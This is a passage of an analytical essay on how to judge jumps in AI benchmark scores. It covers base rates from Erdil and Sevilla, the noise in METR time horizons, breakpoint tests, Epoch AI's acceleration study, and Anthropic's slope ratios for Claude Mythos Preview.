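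The figure is slightly rounded. An improvement two standard deviations above the median has roughly a 2% chance, but it is only e², or 7.4, times the median. With the fitted scatter, a tenfold improvement has a chance of about 1.6%, or once in 61. This is consistent with the paper's conclusion of "once every fifty times at most".

The once-in-50 figure is for an improvement at least ten times as large as the median for a benchmark with the same number of previous records. Most people instead compare a new improvement with the last one, which may have been unusually small. Under the same statistical model, about one improvement in 15 is at least ten times as large as the one before it. Hearing that an AI model "improved ten times as much as its predecessor" should therefore be less surprising than the once-in-50 figure suggests.

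AlexNet's improvement on ImageNet, measured in log-odds, was about 4.7 times the previous year's. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, an improvement is at least 4.7 times the one before it about one time in ten, so one of the most famous results in the field is only mildly unusual. That may be correct, because AlexNet was famous for what it led to as well as for the size of its improvement. It also means that a jump would have to be even larger, relative to the one before it, to be very unusual under the model.

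The researchers tested the model by hiding the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6%, clearly better than the 16.9% from always predicting no improvement, though that is a very weak baseline. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially had an error of 10.8%, and the researchers couldn't tell from the data which version was better.

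They also compared the predicted scatter with the actual errors. Roughly 2% of predictions were off by a factor of 7.4, about as many as they expected. This is the best evidence for the once-in-50 figure, because it doesn't rely only on assuming that ε is normally distributed.

### What the estimate leaves out

No benchmark in the data had more than 13 improvements, and the average was fewer than four. That is too few to estimate the chance of a once-in-50 event from a single benchmark, so the model pools the benchmarks and assumes that they all have the same scatter. If some benchmarks are much more prone to jumps than others, the 2% estimate will be too low for those and too high for the rest.

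The data stops in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Most of the records came from research papers about a particular task, whereas a company today releases one general model and reports its scores on dozens of benchmarks at once. Counting unusually large improvements can also miss fast progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions written by experts. If that gain came in ten equal records of 3 points each, none would count as unusually large.

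Another gap is that the once-in-50 figure is a rate per improvement, so it doesn't account for how long each improvement took. A large improvement after three years without a record may only bring progress back to the old trend, in which case it would be few or no years early by AI Impacts' formula. If improvements of ordinary size started arriving every week, progress would accelerate dramatically, but none of them would count as unusual under the model.

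Erdil and Sevilla also left out what they call trend breaks, in which slow progress suddenly becomes fast. They saw a few in the speedrunning data, but most of the 25 categories had none and no category seemed to have two, so they had too little data to model them. Their estimate therefore covers single large improvements and can't be used as a base rate for lasting changes in the rate of progress.

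### Growth, saturation and bursts

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied whole benchmark histories. They gathered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from the same website. They kept the 1,079 record histories with at least five entries over at least a year, and used a neural network to group these by the shape of the curve.

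| Shape of the record curve | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 22% is compatible with Erdil and Sevilla's 2%, because a history contains several improvements and each is another chance for a jump. If every improvement has a 2% chance of being a jump, a history with 4 improvements has an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a history with 13 has a 23% chance. The 22% is near the top of that range.

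The two studies also define a jump differently. Ott and colleagues sorted curves by shape, which doesn't measure how large a burst was. Scores of 70.0, 70.1, 70.2 and 71.5 could look like stagnation followed by a burst, although few people would call a gain of 1.3 points a breakthrough. The method also had to put every curve in one of three groups, even curves that fit none of them well. I would treat the 22% as a rough upper limit on the share of these histories that contain a jump that matters.

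A burst can also reflect a lack of earlier attempts. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and a small minority of datasets accounted for half of all use. Among language datasets that first appeared in 2018, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as all the others combined. If a benchmark's record is flat for two years, perhaps nobody tried to beat it. Paul Christiano expects jumps in this situation and isn't impressed by them.

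A benchmark's choice of questions can also cause a burst. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a model can improve a lot within a range of difficulty without changing its score, if the benchmark has no questions in that range. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, 50 very hard ones and nothing between. A steadily improving model's score will rise to 50%, stay there while the model learns to solve problems of medium difficulty, and then rise sharply when it starts solving the very hard ones.

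Ott and colleagues mapped progress across tasks with another measure, each improvement's share of the total gain between the benchmark's first and last records. With records of 50, 52, 54 and 70, the last improvement is 16 of 20 points, or 80% of all progress. If a later model scores 90, the same improvement becomes 16 of 40 points, or 40%. The measure is fine for describing past progress, but it can't be used to judge a new result, because the new result is always the last record and its share can only fall as later records are added.

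Their map for language tasks shows a slight cluster of large improvements in 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language models got much better at that time, while benchmark scores still had room to rise. This matters for counting jumps because one advance can produce jumps on many benchmarks at once.

### Does the last gain predict the next one?

So far, the base rate has assumed that a benchmark's past helps predict its future. A 2022 blog post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, claimed that for individual tasks it doesn't help at all. The post used families of language models of increasing size to test whether the tasks that improved most from a small model to a medium one also improved most from the medium model to a large one.

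For DeepMind's Gopher models, the correlation across tasks between the first gain and the second was about zero on both BIG-bench and MMLU, and switching from percentages to log-odds made no difference. Gains on Gopher also didn't predict gains on its successor, Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM, the first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second.

Several readers objected that the tasks were too noisy for this test. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, which alone gives a standard error of 5 points at a score of 50%. The post's author replied that noise should make the correlation negative. The medium model's score is part of both gains, so if that model got lucky, the first gain will look too big and the second too small. The author had found such a correlation among the smallest Gopher models, which barely beat guessing.

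This reply is correct, but it undermines the post's conclusion. As another reader noticed, if noise pushes the correlation below zero and the actual correlation is zero, something must be pushing it back up. We can work out how much. Suppose each task has its own steady rate of improvement, and these rates have a standard deviation of τ across tasks. Each score also has random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Then:

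correlation = (τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

If all tasks improve at the same rate (τ = 0), the correlation is −0.5. If τ and σ are both 5 points, the correlation is zero, even though some tasks consistently improve faster than others. If each task then had ten times as many questions, σ would fall to about 1.6 points and the correlation would rise to 0.75. So the correlation can be zero even when better tests would show that progress is fairly predictable.

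The author reasonably thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel out every time. But the comparisons weren't very independent. Gwern, a reader, argued that comparing 62 tasks on a single set of models is closer to one observation than to 62. A different training run would have changed many of the scores together. Another reader thought the PaLM results did show a positive correlation.

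The post shows that the most recent gain on a small test is a terrible forecast of the next one. An analyst who sees a task improve by 3 points and then by 15 shouldn't be very surprised, because 3 points was never a good estimate of the trend. But I don't think the post shows that progress on a task is inherently unpredictable.

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict because much of the noise cancels. David Owen, who studied how well scores can be extrapolated to larger models, likewise reported in 2024 that errors were bigger for single tasks than for averages. These tests all used models now several generations old. They also predicted scores from a model's size or computing power, so they don't directly show how far a score will stray from a trend over time.

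### Why popular benchmarks look smooth

Researchers' habits may make progress look smoother than it is. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train. He considers it a relatively large advance and says removing it from later models would make them much worse. But the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

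Greenblatt's explanation is that researchers with a new technique wanted to set a record, and stopped tuning their system once they had one. The rest of the benefit then appeared in later papers that combined the technique with other improvements. For example, suppose a new idea could reduce an error rate from 5% to 4%. If the first team stops at 4.9% and nine later papers each cut it by another 0.1 percentage points, the history of records will contain ten small improvements and no jump.

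This should affect counts like Erdil and Sevilla's more than charts of progress over time. If the ten papers all come out within six months, a chart with dates will show a steep fall, but a list of improvements by size will look ordinary.

The argument has limits. Greenblatt notes that residual networks, another advance of the same period, beat the record by a wide margin, presumably because that was easy. Some of ImageNet's labels are also wrong, so an error rate of 5% was already close to the minimum, and the record may have been moving slowly because there was little left to gain. One reader thought the real progress by then was happening elsewhere, for instance in models that could classify the images without training on ImageNet's examples.

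Greenblatt mainly worries that smooth benchmark trends are poor evidence that progress will be smooth in a future with much more investment and different incentives. To some extent that future has arrived. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how funders direct capital to companies whose models score well, which gives companies good reason to beat records by as much as they can. Companies also save up many improvements for one release. Both factors should make records jumpier than they were when each paper introduced one technique, though I know of no study that has measured the effect.

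One reader replied that people will also be trying hard to make small improvements just before AGI, so the same incentives should still smooth progress. Another reader thought small advances can fill in the curve without preventing a big one. I find the second point more convincing. A researcher who stops after beating the record can hide a bigger possible jump, but someone else may keep going.

### Twenty-two steps since GPT-4

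For a more recent count, we can use the ECI, which covers the current style of release. Epoch AI has published a table of scores up to June 2026. Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 and taking each model that beat all earlier ones, there are 22 steps up to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The median step is about 1 point. Only two are bigger than 3 points, and they came one after the other:

- o1-preview, in September 2024, scored 135.9. The previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130.0, so the step was 5.9 points.
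- o1, in December 2024, scored 142.7. This was 6.2 points above o1-mini, a smaller model that had come out on the same day as o1-preview and scored slightly higher.

These were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The two steps add up to 12 points, a third of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

Neither step was ten times the median. If one step in 50 is that large, the chance of seeing none in 22 is 64%, so this result is consistent with Erdil and Sevilla's estimate but is only weak evidence for it.

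The count depends on how we treat models released on the same day. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro together, and they count above as two steps of 0.7 and 2.7 points. If we combine same-day releases, 16 steps remain (Epoch AI counts 17 leaders after GPT-4) and the median rises to about 1.5 points. The two GPT-5.5 steps become one of 3.4 points, which makes three steps above 3 points instead of two. Either way, the two steps of late 2024 are about twice as big as any other.

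Many of the small steps may not be real. The interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from 127.3 to 137.5, and most others are also several points wide, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence of a real difference. Epoch AI acknowledges that some changes of leader are within the margin of error. Even the intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview overlap. The evidence for a jump in late 2024 is stronger if we combine the steps from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview and from o1-preview to o1, because o1's interval starts at 140.1, above the top of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

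How early the reasoning models came depends almost entirely on the reference trend. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 4.2 points in 15 months, or 3.3 points a year. Epoch AI has calculated rates of 6 points a year for models that don't use reasoning and 14 points a year for the frontier since September 2024. The table shows the result of the years-early formula for each rate, counting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

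| Reference trend | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year | 19 months early | 40 months early |
| 6 points a year | 9 months early | 20 months early |
| 14 points a year | 2 months early | 5 months early |

A rate of 15 points a year, which is also a common estimate for the later period, still makes o1-preview about 2 months early.

The 3.3-point rate is the right one for judging how surprising o1-preview was in September 2024, because it is the only one based solely on earlier results. But the estimate is fragile, because it relies on two endpoints 4.2 points apart, each with a margin of error wider than that gap. The 14-point rate includes the progress that followed o1-preview, so using it means assuming that fast progress was normal, which is partly why the jump looks small. Whether reasoning models changed the rate for good is a separate question that requires the later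 data.

Robin Hanson said he would take two big results in a row more seriously than one. Here there were two, only three months apart, but both came from the same company using the same new method, so they are closer to one event than to two.

The count also stops before the most recent releases. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, has since put the frontier at 174. Its figures start with GPT-4 at 122, while the table used here has it at 125.8, so they must come from a different edition of the index. Subtracting GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3 from 174 would therefore not give a reliable step size.

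### Searching many benchmarks

Schaeffer and colleagues' warning about searching many curves for jumps also applies to new releases. If a new model sets records on 40 benchmarks, and each record has an independent 2% chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%.

| Independent benchmarks | Chance of at least one jump |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 55% |
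| 100 | 87% |

If companies release four such models in a year, the chance of a jump on at least one benchmark is 96%. We should therefore expect a headline about a startling benchmark score almost every year, even if nothing unusual is happening.

One remedy is to require a bigger jump when more benchmarks are checked. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 40 benchmarks at 5%, the chance of one on each benchmark should be only about 0.13%. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, an improvement that rare is about 26 times the median, while one with a 2% chance is about 9 times the median. Another remedy is to choose one benchmark before the AI model is released. An improvement of about 9 times the median on that benchmark then still has a 2% chance, whatever the results on the other 39.

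Real benchmarks aren't independent, because a better model tends to improve on several at once. Suppose the 40 benchmarks form eight groups of five, and all five in a group always jump together. There are then eight separate chances for a jump, so the probability of seeing at least one falls from 55% to 15%, but each jump appears on five benchmarks.

This makes it easy to overestimate the evidence. If the 40 benchmarks were independent, the probability of five or more jumps would be about 0.1%, and we should conclude that something unusual had happened. With the eight groups, the probability is 15%. If five coding benchmarks all jump, the model may only have gotten better at coding. Jumps in coding, translation and chemistry would be more persuasive because those tests have less in common.

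A model's rank can also depend on which benchmark tasks researchers happen to include. *Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers describe record results, cites earlier work on this "benchmark lottery" and adds that few researchers report their uncertainty well. One forecasting benchmark did publish confidence intervals, which showed that gaps between the top models were often too small to distinguish from chance.

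A company announcing a model has an incentive to feature the benchmarks on which the model did best. If it ran 40 tests and published the ten best results, an outsider who corrects for ten benchmarks will correct for too few. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick scores, and tries to reduce the effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that publish results whether or not they are good. Someone judging a single striking score can also check how the model did on tests the company didn't choose.

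## Telling a single step from a faster trend or noise

A score can be well above the trend even when the gap is within the score's margin of error. An analyst should therefore check how precise the score is before asking whether a jump is a single step or the start of faster progress.

### The error in one score

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, but the model was only two months ahead of the trend. The interval is also lopsided, since its upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end.

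Both the width and the lopsidedness come from the curve that METR fits to each system's results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

α is higher for more capable systems, and β is how far the log-odds fall when tasks get twice as long. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds reach zero. If the system fails on many of the longer tasks, that point is in the middle of the data and the estimate is fairly stable. If it solves most of them, the curve reaches 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate.

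For example, suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten 16-hour ones, and a system solves six of them. Its log-odds of success at 16 hours are about 0.4. If the log-odds fall by 0.4 with each doubling of task length, the horizon is 32 hours, but if they fall by 0.2, it is 65 hours. If the system solved seven of the ten tasks instead of six, the horizon with the steeper fall would be 70 hours instead of 32.

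Joel Becker of METR described the same problem to Lee, saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour estimate was also out of date, because METR had found a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions that fixing the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and those of earlier models by less. The mistake had therefore made recent progress look slightly faster than it was.

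METR's headline method estimates β, which measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, separately for each system. If all systems share one β, the failures of weaker systems also inform the estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that this variant, which METR had also tried, predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures.

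### Too few long tasks

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that determined most of the 2025 estimates. With 14 pass-or-fail tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. METR runs each task six times, which averages out lucky runs but doesn't add tasks.

In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long. The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty at first, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026). But METR added Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and METR's progress report for February (METR, 2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

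The human times are uncertain too. METR usually has about four people attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included, and the intervals became 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

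An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the slope. The slope changes only if the error depends on task length. For example, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and recent progress look slower than it was.

The long-term trend is much better established than any single point on it. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), likewise said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and the post's author considers it obviously better.

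Two models can differ in ability even if their intervals overlap. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy task or a wrong human time affects both horizons. An analyst should calculate the uncertainty in the ratio of the two horizons, for instance by recomputing both on many random draws of the tasks. The interval for the ratio can be much narrower than one would expect from the separate intervals.

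Another quick check is to look at the horizon at a second success rate. A reader of *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post about the faster trend, noticed that Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was roughly on the straight line through two earlier models, o3 and GPT-5.2. The 80% horizon requires less extrapolation than the 50% horizon because the curve passes 80% at shorter tasks, so the reader's observation suggests that much of the excess at 50% was noise. The excess could also be real, if the model improved more on tasks it sometimes fails than on tasks it nearly always completes.

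### METR's new tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 addresses the shortage of long tasks. Kinniment and colleagues conclude in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, relying on MIT Technology Review, reports that the team found some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

That finding is compatible with either a step or a faster trend that began earlier. It counts against the idea that progress on these tasks has stalled.

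The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A change of slope on tasks that a computer can check may therefore be much smaller, or absent, on other tasks.

A difference between task suites can also look like a jump if older models' horizons come from the old suite and newer models' horizons come from the new one. The safest remedy is to test some older models on the new tasks and compare only results from the same suite. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it retested 14 of 33 models on the new tasks, and most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals.

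Longer tasks won't remove the uncertainty about human times either. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. An analyst should check how many of the longest tasks have measured human times before relying on a horizon of weeks.

### Letting curves compete

If measurement error can't explain the whole jump, the next test is whether an accelerating curve predicts later results better than a straight line. A better fit to the existing data isn't enough, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits better.

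For example, the first five scores in the invented series from the first section were 10, 12, 14, 16 and 24. A straight line fitted to these scores has a total squared error of 14.4, while a quadratic (a curve whose slope changes steadily) has a total squared error of 4.1. The line predicts 24.8 and 28 for the next two periods, and the quadratic predicts 30.8 and 40. The table shows the typical size of each curve's error on those two periods (the root mean square error) under the three explanations.

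| Next two scores | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 22 (outlier) | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| 26 and 28 (step) | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| 32 and 40 (slope change) | 9.9 | 0.8 |

The quadratic fits the first five scores better in every case, but predicts the next two better only if the slope has changed. At period five, the evidence for acceleration depends entirely on one score, the 24. The first four scores are on a straight line, so without the 24 both curves predict 18, 20 and 22.

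Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied both checks to real data in April. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. On each measure, it compared eight curves:

- one straight line for all models
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
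- a line that may bend once
- a line whose slope grows logarithmically
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data and used it to predict all later data, then added one more observation to the training data and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first training period ended in June 2024. Epoch AI measured errors over several forecasting periods but chose six months as the main one beforehand, so it couldn't pick the period with the most exciting result.

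They also prepared the data in four ways. Two used individual releases, either record-setting models or the main numbered models from three large companies. The other two converted the records into daily values so that periods with many releases wouldn't count for more. One kept the record flat between releases, and the other raised it gradually. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

To see whether a result depended on a few scores, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions. Another curve also counted as one of the best if it beat the overall best one in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 observations, one influential score is enough to meet that threshold. Epoch AI calls the check approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal statistical test.

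### A jump and a faster trend together

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models, so a step combined with a faster trend described the data best.

So the steps of late 2024 mattered more than their size suggests. If o1-preview and o1 had been only a step, an analyst could have raised the old trend line by the size of the jump and kept its slope. But forecasts made that way would have fallen further behind with each new generation of reasoning models.

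Other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. A steeper straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola may be nearly identical over six months, but they differ a lot in the long run, and the hyperbola eventually reaches infinity.

The winning description also benefited from hindsight, which an analyst won't have during the next jump. Someone had to choose "reasoning model" as the category, and by 2026 everyone knew that these models had succeeded. No reasoning model had come out by June 2024, so nobody could have fitted a second line then. The test shows that the split helped to predict progress after reasoning models arrived, but not that it could have predicted their arrival.

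The category also doesn't identify the cause. At about the time that models started to write out their reasoning, companies also began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing power to run their models. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line as the best fit. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. But the WeirdML index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the earlier slope is uncertain and a real acceleration could easily go unnoticed.

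The three positive results are less independent than they look. All of them are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The version of the ECI that Ho and colleagues describe also shares FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and the OTIS Mock AIME with Epoch AI's mathematics index, and it includes WeirdML. I therefore consider the results good evidence of acceleration in coding and mathematics, but much weaker evidence of acceleration elsewhere.

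### Whether the scale is even

To use any of these curves, we have to assume that a rise of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the vertical axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this isn't true of any measure of AI capability. Lewis notes that we can say the temperature rose twice as much on one day as on another because a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but that a point on a benchmark doesn't always represent the same amount of ability.

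Nguyen and Fithian found a case of this in METR's data. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long people took to do it. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

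GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1's was about 40 minutes in December 2024. Models crossed the flat region during the same period when the trend seemed to speed up, so part of the acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The flat region can't explain the acceleration in the ECI, which doesn't use human times. Lewis's objection still applies to that index, but two scales built differently would have to be uneven in the same place to create the same false acceleration. His argument weakens precise claims such as "2.4 times as fast" more than it weakens the claim that progress sped up at all.

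### Fitting two lines

A breakpoint test estimates when a trend changed and by how much. In its simplest form, the analyst fits one line to the data before a certain date and another to the data after it, so that the two lines meet at that date. A computer repeats this for every possible date and keeps the date with the smallest total error. Dividing the second slope by the first gives the acceleration.

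If the lines have to meet, a step will look like a slope change. In the step version of the invented series (10, 12, 14, 16, 24, 26, 28), the best pair of joined lines has a slope of 2 up to period three and 3.8 afterwards. This fit makes progress look 1.9 times as fast after the break, though the rate was the same before and after the jump. It also puts the break at period three, though the last score on the old trend came in period four. An analyst who suspects a step should let the second line start at a different level, as Epoch AI's separate lines do.

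Choosing the date of a break after seeing the data causes another error. Suppose eight successive gains are 3, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 2 points, and the underlying rate stayed at 2. An analyst who decided beforehand to compare the first four gains with the last four would get averages of 1.75 and 2.25, a ratio of 1.3. An analyst who tried every break and picked the largest change would split the gains after the fifth, getting averages of 1.6 and 2.7, a ratio of 1.7. Picking the largest change exaggerates it on average, so a significance test that assumes the date was fixed in advance will give too many false alarms.

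One good way to correct for this is to choose the date in advance for a reason outside the data, such as a new training method, and test only that date. Another is to simulate many series with no break, run the same search on each, and see how often it finds a ratio as large as the one in the real data.

The analyst also has to choose how far back the first line goes. A slow stretch just before the break makes the acceleration look bigger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned of this problem in its own estimate for Anthropic, because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

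### Why two points prove little

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so when the final segment has only two releases, the analyst has to estimate its error using information from outside the segment.

Suppose each ECI score has a standard error of 2 points. If two releases are three months apart, the slope between them has a standard error of about 11 points a year. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so even if that rate hasn't changed, the measured slope could easily be from −8 to 36. With five releases spread evenly over a year, the standard error falls to 2.5 points a year, which is small enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

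The extra time matters more than the extra releases. Two releases a year apart would give a standard error of 2.8 points a year, nearly as small as with five releases, though the analyst couldn't tell whether one of them was an outlier. Ten releases within a month would still give a very imprecise estimate of the annual rate.

### How quickly an acceleration shows

Ho and colleagues tested how soon a breakpoint method would detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They simulated hundreds of AI models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. At a chosen date, the models' rate of improvement rose by a factor of two, four or eight. They calculated capabilities from the simulated scores, fitted two lines to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slopes passed a set threshold. The method had to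 estimate the date of the break, as an analyst would with real data.

With moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the biggest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a bigger acceleration wasn't much easier to detect.

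The method is fast partly because it is easy to trigger. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If progress had really accelerated in 10 of 100 cases and the method caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms among the other 90, so only 23% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues consider their detection method fairly ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases to investigate.

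The estimate of two to three months also assumes that the only alternative to an acceleration is a steady trend, since the simulations didn't include steps. If the rate doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year, capability will be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. A single step of 3.5 points would put it in the same place, so it takes longer to tell an acceleration from a step.

When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real data from 2023 onwards, it found a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale, a 1.95-fold increase that fell just short of their twofold threshold. When they added the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to 1.7, with a break in mid-2024. Both ratios are close to the 1.75 implied if the doubling time of horizons fell from seven months to four.

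The April 2024 date is a little odd, because o1-preview came out five months later. Progress may have started to speed up before reasoning models, but a jump can also produce an early break and a ratio near two if the fitted lines have to meet, as they did in the invented series. The paper alone can't show how much of the 1.95 ratio is a lasting change. Epoch AI's later comparison is better evidence, because it included more reasoning models and allowed for a jump and a new slope together.

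### What the next releases would show

An acceleration can also be real but temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025, with a doubling about every 3.5 months, would slow once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Two years at that rate, followed by a return to the old trend of seven-month doublings, would leave horizons about ten times as long as if the old trend had continued throughout. On a chart covering ten years, those two years would look much like a step.

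The table applies the competing explanations to Claude Opus 4.6. The reference trend starts from GPT-5.2's 6-hour horizon in December 2025 and doubles every four months. For the two kinds of faster progress, I assume the horizon doubles every two months, as the rise from 6 to 12 hours would imply if both estimates were exact. The temporary speed-up ends in June. The second column shows what METR should find if it retests Opus 4.6 on a new set of tasks, and the others show the horizon of a new frontier model at each date.

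| Explanation | Opus 4.6 retested | June 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 8.5 hours | 17 hours | 34 hours | 68 hours |
| One unusually good model | 12 hours | 17 hours | 34 hours | 68 hours |
| Step | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Temporary speed-up | 12 hours | 48 hours | 96 hours | 192 hours |
| Lasting slope change | 12 hours | 48 hours | 192 hours | 768 hours |

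A lasting slope change should be obvious by the second release, when it would put the horizon at more than five times the reference trend's value. A step is much harder to confirm because it stays only half a doubling above the trend. If individual estimates are typically off by half a doubling, it would take four later releases for their average to be two standard errors above the old trend.

Every prediction from June onwards is above 16 hours, where METR considers its older suite unreliable. Testing more releases on that suite would not have settled the question, so an analyst needs to test new releases on the longer tasks and retest the older models on them.

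## Judging the jumps reported in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Its cybersecurity skills alarmed many people, and Anthropic did not release it to the public. The model scored well above the company's earlier trend, but without scores from later models, nobody could tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

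### Two slope ratios from one model

Anthropic published the evidence in the model's system card, a document describing how it tested the model. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models had improved along a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview. Anthropic tried two possible breakpoints and compared the rates of improvement before and after each.

| Breakpoint | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Ratio |
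|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both ratios describe the same jump. Suppose a model arrives m months early, and the last model on the old trend came out t months before it. The company has then made t + m months of ordinary progress in t months, so:

slope ratio = 1 + m / t

Anthropic gave a value for m nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a rate of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months early. The ratio is about 3.6 when measured from Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, and about 2.2 when measured from Opus 4.5, which came out a little over four months before. Anthropic's own ratios are further apart because it fitted lines to the scores and used slightly higher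 earlier rates, but most of the difference between the ratios comes from dividing the same five months by a shorter or longer gap.

The annual rate of gain also depends on the release date. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32 points a year, and a month earlier it would have been 96. The residual would have changed by only about a point either way, so it is a much more stable measure of the jump.

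If Mythos Preview was only a step, the ratio should shrink as time passes, even though nothing else changes.

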